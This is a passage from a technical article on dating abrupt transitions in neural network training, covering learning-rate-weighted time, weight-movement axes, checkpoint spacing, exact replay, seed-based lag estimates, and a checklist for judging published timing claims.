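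The match was much worse when some schedules lowered the learning rate during training. The table shows how well three formulas predicted the loss of models with 25 million weights on schedules left out of the fit.

| Formula | R² | Mean absolute error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate sum only | 0.8309 | 0.0378 |
| Sum, plus a term proportional to the fall in the rate | 0.9797 | 0.0077 |
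| Full Multi-Power Law | 0.9975 | 0.0039 |

Different random seeds changed the loss by only about 0.001, so the error of the sum-only formula is far larger than the noise between runs.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut it to 0.00009. The next 3,000 steps added as much to the sum of learning rates as 900 steps at the old rate, so step 11,000 of this run matches step 8,900 of a run that never cut its rate. The run with the cut had the lower loss at matching steps, so the sum alone does not determine the loss. The difference grew from zero to about 0.09 before levelling off. The loss changed so quickly after the cut that they measured it every two steps.

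The full law handles this with a correction:

L(t) = L₀ + A·τ(t)^−α − B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)[1 − (C·ηₖ^−γ·Sₖ(t) + 1)^−β].

Here τ(t) includes the warmup, Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, and the other constants come from the fit. Each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the size of the cut, and the effect builds up as training continues.

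A detector based on the loss can therefore flag a cut in the learning rate as a transition. Plotting the loss against learning-rate-weighted time makes its fall look even steeper, because 3,000 steps after the cut take up as much of the axis as 900 steps before it.

### Why the loss falls when the rate does

Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise keeps pushing the weights off the smooth path. With a lower learning rate, the weights stay closer to that path, so the loss falls even if they have moved no further along it.

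Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, separate the two effects. In their model, the expected loss late in training is approximately

L(τ) ≈ F(τ) + ¼·η(τ)·Tr Σ(τ),

where F is the loss without gradient noise and Tr Σ is the total variance of the gradient between batches. Only F is a function of learning-rate-weighted time alone.

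To test this, they took the loss curve of a constant-rate run, matched it to another schedule by gradient-flow time, and added a correction for the difference in rates. The theory predicts that the constant in the correction is ¼. For transformers of several sizes trained to predict the pixels of small images, a value of 0.21 gave a close match across different schedules and run lengths. For a simpler kind of network, the best value was 0.26. These predictions require both the new schedule and the gradient noise under it.

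For the paper's main result, Qiu and colleagues aligned runs by the fraction of training completed. They trained each model for the length that makes the best use of computation at its size. They subtracted the estimated lowest achievable loss from each loss curve, then divided the result by its final value. The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. When the schedule lowered the learning rate to zero, the curves differed less between model sizes than between random seeds, in some cases for the last half of training.

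Abrupt transitions may not line up the way loss curves do. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not significantly affect the step at which induction heads form. Qiu and colleagues found, in experiments on chess games, that the best training length grew roughly in proportion to model size. If both results held for the same models, doubling a model's size would halve the fraction of training at which its induction heads formed, even though its loss curve aligned with those of models of other sizes.

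### Where learning-rate-weighted time falls short

In the one-weight example, gradient descent diverges once ηh exceeds 2, while gradient flow still converges. In training that uses the full dataset at every step, the steepest curvature often rises to about this limit, an effect called the edge of stability. Qiu and colleagues list it among the limitations of their model, because changing the learning rate can then send the weights into a region with different curvature instead of only changing their speed along the same path. The Multi-Power Law is also slightly less accurate at higher peak learning rates, with R² falling from 0.9975 at 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006.

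Adaptive optimisers also complicate this. Adam, the usual one for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If all gradients shrink tenfold, plain gradient descent moves the weights a tenth as far per step, but Adam soon moves them about as far as before. Qiu and colleagues account for this by rescaling the weights. They assume that the scaling changes slowly and that gradient noise doesn't affect it, but acknowledge that the second assumption is wrong for Adam.

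The first assumption is probably least likely to hold during warmup, when gradients change quickly, and the loss experiments barely test that period. Luo and colleagues used a fixed warmup and began counting steps when it ended. Qiu and colleagues gave all the transformers in their schedule test the same short warmup. So although Pythia's summed learning rate is 3.8 times as large at step 1,000 as at step 512, nobody has shown that the network has made 3.8 times as much progress.

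Batch size also matters, because larger batches reduce gradient noise. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, describe each schedule by its intrinsic time, the same sum of learning rates, and by the ratio of batch size to learning rate, which determines how much noise enters per unit of intrinsic time. They trained language models with 124 million and 300 million weights, raising the batch size in some runs and lowering the learning rate in others so that the ratio followed the same course. The loss curves differed when plotted against steps but nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the result may not hold for Adam.

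The induction-head experiments of Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for different batch sizes. The transition came at about step 3,200 with batches of 16 passages and step 810 with batches of 512. If we ignore warmup and assume that the cosine schedule ends near zero, these dates are equivalent to about 3,200 and 700 steps at the peak rate. The dates differ by a factor of 4.0 in steps and 4.6 in learning-rate-weighted time, so weighting by learning rate makes the alignment slightly worse.

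The final loss also depends on when noise enters during training. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) splits the loss into progress on the task and accumulated noise, whose effect gradually fades as training continues. Two runs with the same total intrinsic time (the sum of their learning rates) can therefore end with different losses because one of them added more noise late. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) fixes both the number of steps and the total intrinsic time, and derives the schedule that leaves the least noise. In that schedule, the learning rate is proportional to 1/√K(T − τ), where K(T − τ) is the effect that noise added at time τ still has at the end of training, T. The rate should be lowest at the end because noise added then has no time to fade.

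A more elaborate clock may not help much. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) tests its own intrinsic clock and finds that, when the clock grows as a power of the step count, it predicts the decay of the loss no better than the step count does. The clock grew in nearly this way in every run on real data that the paper measured. Replacing the step count with a power of it only stretches a logarithmic axis, as warmup does in the Pythia example.

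These tests all compare losses, and none measures when a transition happens inside a network. They make learning-rate-weighted time a reasonable second axis for runs with different schedules and the same batch size, but they don't show that transitions happen at a fixed value of it.

### Plotting against the movement of the weights

How far the weights move in a step depends on the gradient as well as the learning rate. If the weights briefly moved much faster, a change that was gradual relative to the distance they travelled could look abrupt when plotted against steps.

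In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) checked for this in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Its loss drops steeply at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues date each change to the point where the slope of its curve increases most.

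The warmup had ended at step 10,000 and the learning rate was falling smoothly, so a sudden change in the rate could not explain the drop. To test for other changes in step size, they replotted three runs against three measures:

- the norm of the weights, which is their distance from zero, ‖wₜ‖
- their distance from the starting weights, ‖wₜ − w₀‖
- the length of the path they had travelled, Σ‖wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁‖

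The changes remained abrupt on all three axes, which is evidence against a general burst of movement in the weights as the explanation. If the weights had moved ten times as fast as usual during a 2,000-step transition, they would have travelled as far as in 20,000 ordinary steps, and the transition would have looked gradual on the third axis.

This test could still miss a burst in a small part of the network, because the measures combine all the weights. If all weights normally move about equally far, and 1 per cent of them start moving ten times as far per step, the total distance per step rises by only 41 per cent. If 0.1 per cent of them do so, it rises by 5 per cent. A few attention heads could therefore change very quickly with little effect on the axis. The check also relies on plots, and the paper gives no measured width for the transition on each axis.

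Changing the time axis cannot separate events that fall between the same two checkpoints. In the ordinary BERT runs, the ability to predict a hidden word from nearby text seemed to improve at the same time for passages of every length. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical heads with an extra term in the loss, the improvements came earlier in training and one after another, starting with the longest passages. They note that their checkpoints are sparser around the ordinary transition, which may be why the improvements there look simultaneous.

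The suppression experiment also gives better evidence that the heads matter for grammar than any of the plots do. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model chose the grammatical sentence in 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for the ordinary model.

### Path length depends on the checkpoints

Chen and colleagues could only approximate the path length by adding up the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints. A straight line is the shortest route between two points, so the sum can't overestimate the true length. Removing checkpoints lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged.

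The error depends on how much the weights change direction between checkpoints. If they move in a straight line, there is no error. If each step covers the same distance in a new random direction, the distance from the starting point grows only as √G after G steps, so measuring between checkpoints G steps apart recovers about 1/√G of the path length. That is a tenth for a gap of 100 steps and about a thirtieth for a gap of 1,000.

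Real training probably lies between these cases. Suppose each step combines a small movement in a constant direction with a random movement ten times as long.

| Gap in steps | Share of the true path length measured |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

This error would only rescale the axis if the gap between checkpoints and the mix of steady and random movement both stayed constant throughout the run. Uneven gaps distort the axis. In this example, if the gap widens from 10 to 1,000 steps partway through training, the measured distance per step falls by a factor of about 3.2, though the weights move exactly as before. A signal that improves steadily along the true path then seems to improve about three times as fast after the spacing changes, the same kind of false bend that a change in batch size creates.

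The fix is to keep a running total of the length of each update during training. This requires storing one number per step instead of a copy of the weights. For a finished run, using the widest gap between checkpoints to measure the whole path at least keeps the spacing constant along the axis.

### Norm and distance can run backwards

Path length never decreases, so it preserves the order of level crossings, apart from ties. The norm of the weights and their distance from the start can both decrease, so they may not preserve this order. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the norm falls whenever this shrinkage exceeds the growth from learning. The distance from the start falls when the weights move back toward their starting values.

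Suppose the norm rises from 50 to 60 over the first 5,000 steps and then falls to 52. Signal A passes its threshold at step 3,000, when the norm is 56, and signal B at step 8,000, when the norm is 54. On a plot with the norm on the horizontal axis, B's crossing appears to the left of A's, although it happened 5,000 steps later. The curves also double back, so a signal can have two different values at the same norm, which makes "the first crossing" ambiguous.

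This probably didn't affect the order of events in BERT. Chen and colleagues report that the norm of the classifier weights, which they treat as equivalent to their norm axis, rose throughout training and began to rise faster when grammatical ability improved.

Even a quantity that never decreases can make a gradual change look abrupt when used as the time axis, if it almost stops growing. If the norm grows by only 0.1 per cent over 10,000 steps, any change during those steps looks nearly vertical when plotted against it. A transition that stays sharp on such an axis is informative only if the quantity was still growing at a normal rate during the transition.

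## Planning and reporting a timing comparison

A team that controls its own training run can schedule checkpoints to suit the comparison it wants to make. Most of the procedure below also applies to released checkpoints, whose spacing is already fixed, and runs with other random seeds can sometimes make up for wide gaps between them.

### Choose the smallest lag that matters

The shortest lag that would change the conclusion should determine the checkpoint spacing. Suppose a team wants to test for leads like those Xu found in modular arithmetic, the shortest of which was 600 steps. If checkpoints are at most 600 steps apart, at least one will fall between the two events, so their order will be visible. Measuring the lag requires closer spacing, because the recorded lag can be wrong by almost a full gap in either direction. To measure it to within 20 per cent, the gap should be about a fifth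 of the lag, or 120 steps. The same rule works for ratios. If two events are 10 per cent apart, ordering them requires 10 per cent spacing, and measuring the distance between them to the same accuracy requires 2 per cent spacing.

Many teams use whatever checkpoint schedule they already have, find a lag of one checkpoint gap between two transitions, and report it as a measurement, even though the true lag could be anything from a few steps to almost two gaps.

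### Scan first, then save densely

A team can't know exactly when a transition will come, so it can first run a scan that takes little compute to find where dense checkpoints are needed. Every 50 or 100 steps, the scan records a few numbers, such as the test loss, the accuracy on a short test and the norm of the weights, without saving the weights themselves. The team then repeats the run and saves checkpoints densely where those numbers changed. If it can't repeat the run exactly, it can save dense checkpoints during the first run and delete each batch only after checking that the scan found nothing of interest in that period.

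A scan should include a rough version of every detector in the comparison, because it can reveal changes only in what it measures. A scan that tracked only the loss would have missed the dip in name-choice accuracy that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia.

Suppose the scan of a 143,000-step run shows change between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and the team decides on 5 per cent spacing there. Covering this fourfold range takes ln 4 / ln 1.05 = 28.4 gaps, which means 29 checkpoints. Elsewhere, the step number can double from one checkpoint to the next.

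| Stretch of training | Spacing | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 512 | step 0, then powers of two | 11 |
| Steps 1,000 to 3,920 | 5 per cent | 29 |
| Steps 7,840 to 125,440 | doubling | 5 |
| Step 143,000 | end of the run | 1 |

The total is 46 checkpoints, less than a third of Pythia's 154. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the released Pythia series takes up 24 GB for the 70-million-weight model and 436 GB for the 1.4-billion-weight model. At that rate, 46 checkpoints of the larger model would take up about 130 GB.

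In the dense stretch, the gap between checkpoints grows from 50 steps to nearly 200, so a 600-step lead will always be visible there. The lead can be measured to within 20 per cent, or 120 steps, only up to about step 2,400, where the gap passes 120 steps. Saving every 120 steps from there to step 4,000 would maintain that precision with about three more checkpoints.

The larger risk is putting the dense stretch in the wrong place. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads in Pythia start forming at about step 390, before the dense stretch begins at step 1,000. At 5 per cent spacing, each doubling of the range adds about 14 checkpoints, so starting at step 250 instead would add 28 and make the separate checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 unnecessary.

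This budget also has the kind of abrupt change in spacing that Chang and colleagues objected to. At the end of the dense stretch, the gap jumps from about 190 steps to 3,920. A detector that compares neighbouring checkpoints should therefore run only on the dense stretch, and the other checkpoints can serve as references for before and after. A team that wants to apply such a detector to the whole run should use Chang and colleagues' growing gap instead.

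### Fix the rules before looking at the dates

Three plausible thresholds, two time axes and three ways of turning an interval into a date give 18 possible lags from the same two curves. A team that chooses among these lags after computing them can usually find one that agrees with its hypothesis. Teams should therefore write down the axis, thresholds, any smoothing and the reporting convention before computing any dates.

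*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* is a good example of fixing a rule before the main runs and reporting when it was fixed. The study measured how small transformers learning modular addition respond to a brief increase in weight decay. It chose checkpoints from each run using the weight norm and the training loss, but not the response. The rule was developed on five pairs of pilot runs and then kept unchanged for ten new pairs. The paper calls a choice "preregistered" only if it was made before there were any data, and describes choices settled on the pilot runs as frozen after development. Few teams can choose a sensible threshold for a new signal without seeing an example of it, so freezing choices after a pilot is often the realistic option.

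Small details of a rule can matter. The rule here divided the loss into ranges and took the scan point nearest the centre of each. The centre of a range from 0.01 to 1 is 0.505 on a linear scale and 0.1 on a logarithmic one, so a linear scale would have tended to select checkpoints with higher losses. Using the first time a run reached 95 per cent accuracy, and ignoring later relapses, changed the status of 47 scan points.

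### Use the same checkpoints for every detector

A detector with more closely spaced checkpoints than another will tend to give earlier dates. This effect is not limited to comparisons between a loss log and checkpoint measures. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with up to 410 million weights from many random seeds. In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss spiked and the final accuracy was poor. The researchers report that statistics of the weights distinguished these runs from the others long before their accuracy fell.

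The weight statistics were computed at all 154 checkpoints, but after step 3,000 accuracy was measured only once every 10,000 steps. If both had changed at the same step, the change in accuracy would have been recorded an average of 4,500 steps after the change in the weight statistics. This difference in spacing couldn't explain a lead much longer than 10,000 steps, but it would be better to measure accuracy at the missing checkpoints. The weight statistics aren't yet useful as an early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy from them took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

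Public data need to be checked before the comparison starts. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports spliced training logs and a defective checkpoint in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia series, so a sudden change in a curve may come from the data files rather than from training.

### Report intervals

If A happened between steps a₀ and a₁, and B between steps b₀ and b₁, then B lagged A by between b₀ − a₁ and b₁ − a₀ steps. For example, if A crossed its threshold between steps 2,000 and 2,100 and B between steps 2,300 and 2,400, B came 200 to 400 steps later.

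When the intervals overlap, the right word is "unresolved". Papers often call such events simultaneous, which claims much more than the checkpoints can show.

Averaging over several runs can hide the uncertainty from checkpoint spacing. Van der Wal and colleagues date one change in their 160-million-parameter models to step 2,000, with a spread of zero across seeds. Since the previous checkpoint is at step 1,000, the change could have happened up to 1,000 steps apart in different runs.

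### Discard every second checkpoint

The next step is to repeat the whole analysis using only every second checkpoint, and then again using only the checkpoints left out the first time. Any result that changes was sensitive to the spacing. If the detectors date a lasting change to the first checkpoint past a fixed level, a lead of one checkpoint always disappears in one of the two halves, because that half lacks the only checkpoint at which one event had occurred and the other had not. A lead of two or more checkpoints remains in both halves.

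The test is more informative for detectors that smooth, interpolate or search for changepoints, because their behaviour is harder to work out. Rahbar's boundary at step 256 would be a good case to try. Taking every second one of the 19 checkpoints, starting from step 0, gives steps 0, 2, 8, 32, 128, 512, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 143,000. Step 1,000, where the index has its suspicious peak, falls in the other half. If the algorithm found a boundary only in that half, the boundary would probably depend on that one value. But with nine or ten checkpoints in each half and a minimum segment of three, failing to find a boundary in either half would mean little.

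If two level crossings tie on the full set of checkpoints, they will also tie on half of it, so thinning the checkpoints can't reveal a lag between them. Only more closely spaced checkpoints can do that. A tie that remains after halving the checkpoints is therefore not evidence that the crossings happened at the same time.

### Repeat on a second time axis

This check matters most for dates based on slopes or bends, because their order can depend on the axis. If the order differs between axes, researchers should report that and either justify one axis or use level crossings instead.

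The second axis should differ from the first where the transition happens. In the run by Manna and colleagues, for example, the settings list a warmup of 32,000 steps and the last checkpoint is at step 30,800, so the learning rate would have been rising the whole time. Learning-rate-weighted time then grows with the square of the step. They argue that most of the model's grammatical structure is in place by steps 5,000 to 7,000. That is 16 to 23 per cent of the way to the last checkpoint in steps, but only 3 to 5 per cent in learning-rate-weighted time.

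The slow start may also explain one of their signals. Attention weights at neighbouring checkpoints were almost identical during the first 10,000 steps, less similar later, and more similar again towards the end. They interpreted this as a sequence of training phases. But the early checkpoints are closer together and the learning rate was low, and either would make the weights at neighbouring checkpoints look alike. Comparing checkpoints a fixed distance apart, first in steps and then in learning-rate-weighted time, would help separate these effects from real phases.

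### Recovering checkpoints that nobody saved

If a team can repeat a run exactly, it can recover any checkpoint it failed to save. *Response-Relevant Information* used this method for all its checkpoints. It first trained each run for 30,000 steps without saving checkpoints, recording the losses, accuracies, weight norm and a hash of the model every 100 steps. The hash is a short code computed from all the weights, and it would almost certainly change if even one bit of one weight changed. After applying the selection rule, the study retrained each run from its seed and saved the weights only at the selected steps, which gave 145 checkpoints across 20 runs. At each selected step, the program compared the hash, training loss and weight norm with the values from the first pass and stopped the run if any of them differed.

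The hash matters because weaker checks can pass by accident. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* notes that two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. The study also switched on deterministic settings in the training software. Before its measurements, it continued training twice from each of three checkpoints and required the weights, the optimiser's stored values and the raw outputs to match bit for bit.

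Rerunning training saves storage but takes more computation the later the transition comes. Rerunning Pythia to step 4,000 takes under 3 per cent of the computation of the full run, while recovering a checkpoint at step 100,000 takes 70 per cent. Starting from a saved checkpoint partway through takes less, but it requires the optimiser's stored values and the exact position in the data as well as the weights. If there is any doubt, saving extra checkpoints is usually the better choice. Each run by Chang and colleagues takes about two and a half weeks on one RTX A6000 graphics card, whereas 100 extra copies of the model's 124 million weights would fill about 50 GB at four bytes per weight.

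Manna and colleagues used repeated runs differently, in a method they call staged checkpoint capture. They describe training one configuration 28 times with the same seed, increasing the interval between saves from 50 to 1,000 steps in increments of 50, and then from 1,500 to 5,000 in increments of 500. They say they increased the interval because the model changes fastest early on, so later checkpoints can be sparser.

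Taken literally, the procedure does far more training than it needs to. All the intervals are multiples of 50, so the first run saves a checkpoint at every step where a later run does. Six of the runs would save one at step 1,000, and comparing these could have tested whether the runs were identical without extra training, but the paper reports no such comparison. If the runs diverged, a series assembled from several of them could jump wherever it switches from one run to another, and a changepoint detector might mistake the jump for a transition.

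### What limits exact replay

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In the 16-bit format called FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A graphics processor splits large sums into parts that it computes in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can vary.

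*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) divides the sources of variation into software randomness, such as data shuffling, and hardware effects, such as the choice of algorithm and the order of sums. Fixing the seeds controls most of the software randomness. Deterministic settings control much of the hardware variation, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. With large models, teams also split individual matrix multiplications across several processors (tensor parallelism), and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that changing the number of processors changes the numerical results. A team that reruns an old model on whatever hardware it now has should expect at least one of these differences.

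Exact replay is still possible at scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as deterministic from end to end. It also cites a loss of about 20 per cent in matrix-multiplication speed for routines that fix the order of sums, although that figure comes from running finished models. A team has to accept such slowdowns before the original run, and most released models come from runs that nobody set up this way.

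Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia with the same seed and code on different hardware. The new run followed a similar course, but the resulting model was only about as closely related to the original as a model trained on a different data order. Early transitions take the least compute to rerun, but they may be the hardest to reproduce exactly. *Response-Relevant Information* cites work by Kwok and colleagues, who slightly perturbed networks at different moments and found that the perturbation had by far the largest effect early in training.

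A team can still use an inexact rerun as a separate run, applying every detector to it and comparing the dates they give, as with Dahiya and Blondin's densely saved Pythia. The team shouldn't use the new checkpoints to fill gaps in the original series.

### Estimating a lag from many seeds

Several runs of a released model can give an estimate of a lag between two changes that is too short to measure in one run, even if all the runs have the same wide gaps between checkpoints. When the gap of G steps is longer than the lag of d steps, the changes appear at different checkpoints with probability d/G. If this happens in three of ten runs, the estimated lag is 0.3 gaps, or 300 steps with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, but ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty.

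| Runs out of ten without a tie | Estimated lag, in gaps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |

One run with checkpoints every 100 steps would measure a 300-step lag better than ten runs with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The method is mainly useful for models that are too expensive to retrain.

If the lag varies from run to run, the share estimates the average lag, provided the same event always comes first. When either event could come first, the order needs a separate test. If the order were random in each run, six runs without ties would all show the same order about 3 per cent of the time, and three would do so 25 per cent of the time.

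The method also assumes that the transition falls at different places within the gap in different runs. Suppose the lag is 300 steps and the first change always comes between steps 1,300 and 1,500. The second then comes between steps 1,600 and 1,800, so all ten runs tie and the estimated lag is zero. If the first change instead comes between steps 1,750 and 1,950, the second always comes after step 2,000, so no run ties and the estimated lag is a full gap. If the dates have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of half a gap, this bias is negligible (under 0.01 gaps). With a standard deviation of a quarter of a gap, it can reach almost 0.2 gaps.

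The PolyPythias are the best public resource for this. There are ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each size into five states according to statistics of their weights, and recorded when runs moved from one state to the next. Their averages and spreads across seeds, in thousands of steps, give an idea of how much timing varies. (The 410-million row leaves out the two runs with loss spikes.)

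| Weights | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Except for the first change in the 160-million-parameter models, all of these spreads exceed half of the 1,000-step gap, so the method could work for changes that vary this much. However, Van der Wal and colleagues warn that the early changes may happen too consistently across seeds to reveal how they relate to the formation of circuits such as induction heads. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' settings, the time at which induction heads formed varied by only about 5 per cent between seeds. At step 390 that would be about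 20 steps, but Pythia's checkpoints there are 256 steps apart, so ten seeds would give nearly the same result as one.

Anyone who uses these runs should decide in advance what to do with seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, which have loss spikes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that seed 3 behaved anomalously. It also used special 160-million-parameter versions meant to vary either the starting weights or the data order while holding the other fixed. Runs labelled as differing only in starting weights were very similar, so the paper suggests that data order may matter more. But Tang and colleagues report that the released checkpoints with this label do not vary the starting weights, which would explain the similarity. The ordinary seeds change both, so they are safer for estimating a lag.

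### A checklist for published claims

- How far apart were the checkpoints around the claimed date? The average over the whole run says little about this.
- Did every detector use the same checkpoints and the same rule for turning an interval into a date?
- If the claim is a lead, is it at least two gaps long? A lead of one gap may come from events only a few steps apart.
- If the claim is a coincidence, how long a lag could the gap have hidden, and how many dates were plausible beforehand?
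- When did the authors choose the thresholds, smoothing and time axis, and how many other detectors did they try?
- Do the dates depend on slopes, bends or minima? If so, do they hold up on another axis and with half of the checkpoints?
- Do all the checkpoints come from one run? If some come from a rerun, did the authors compare hashes?
- How many independent runs show the same order, and did the dates vary between them by at least half a gap?
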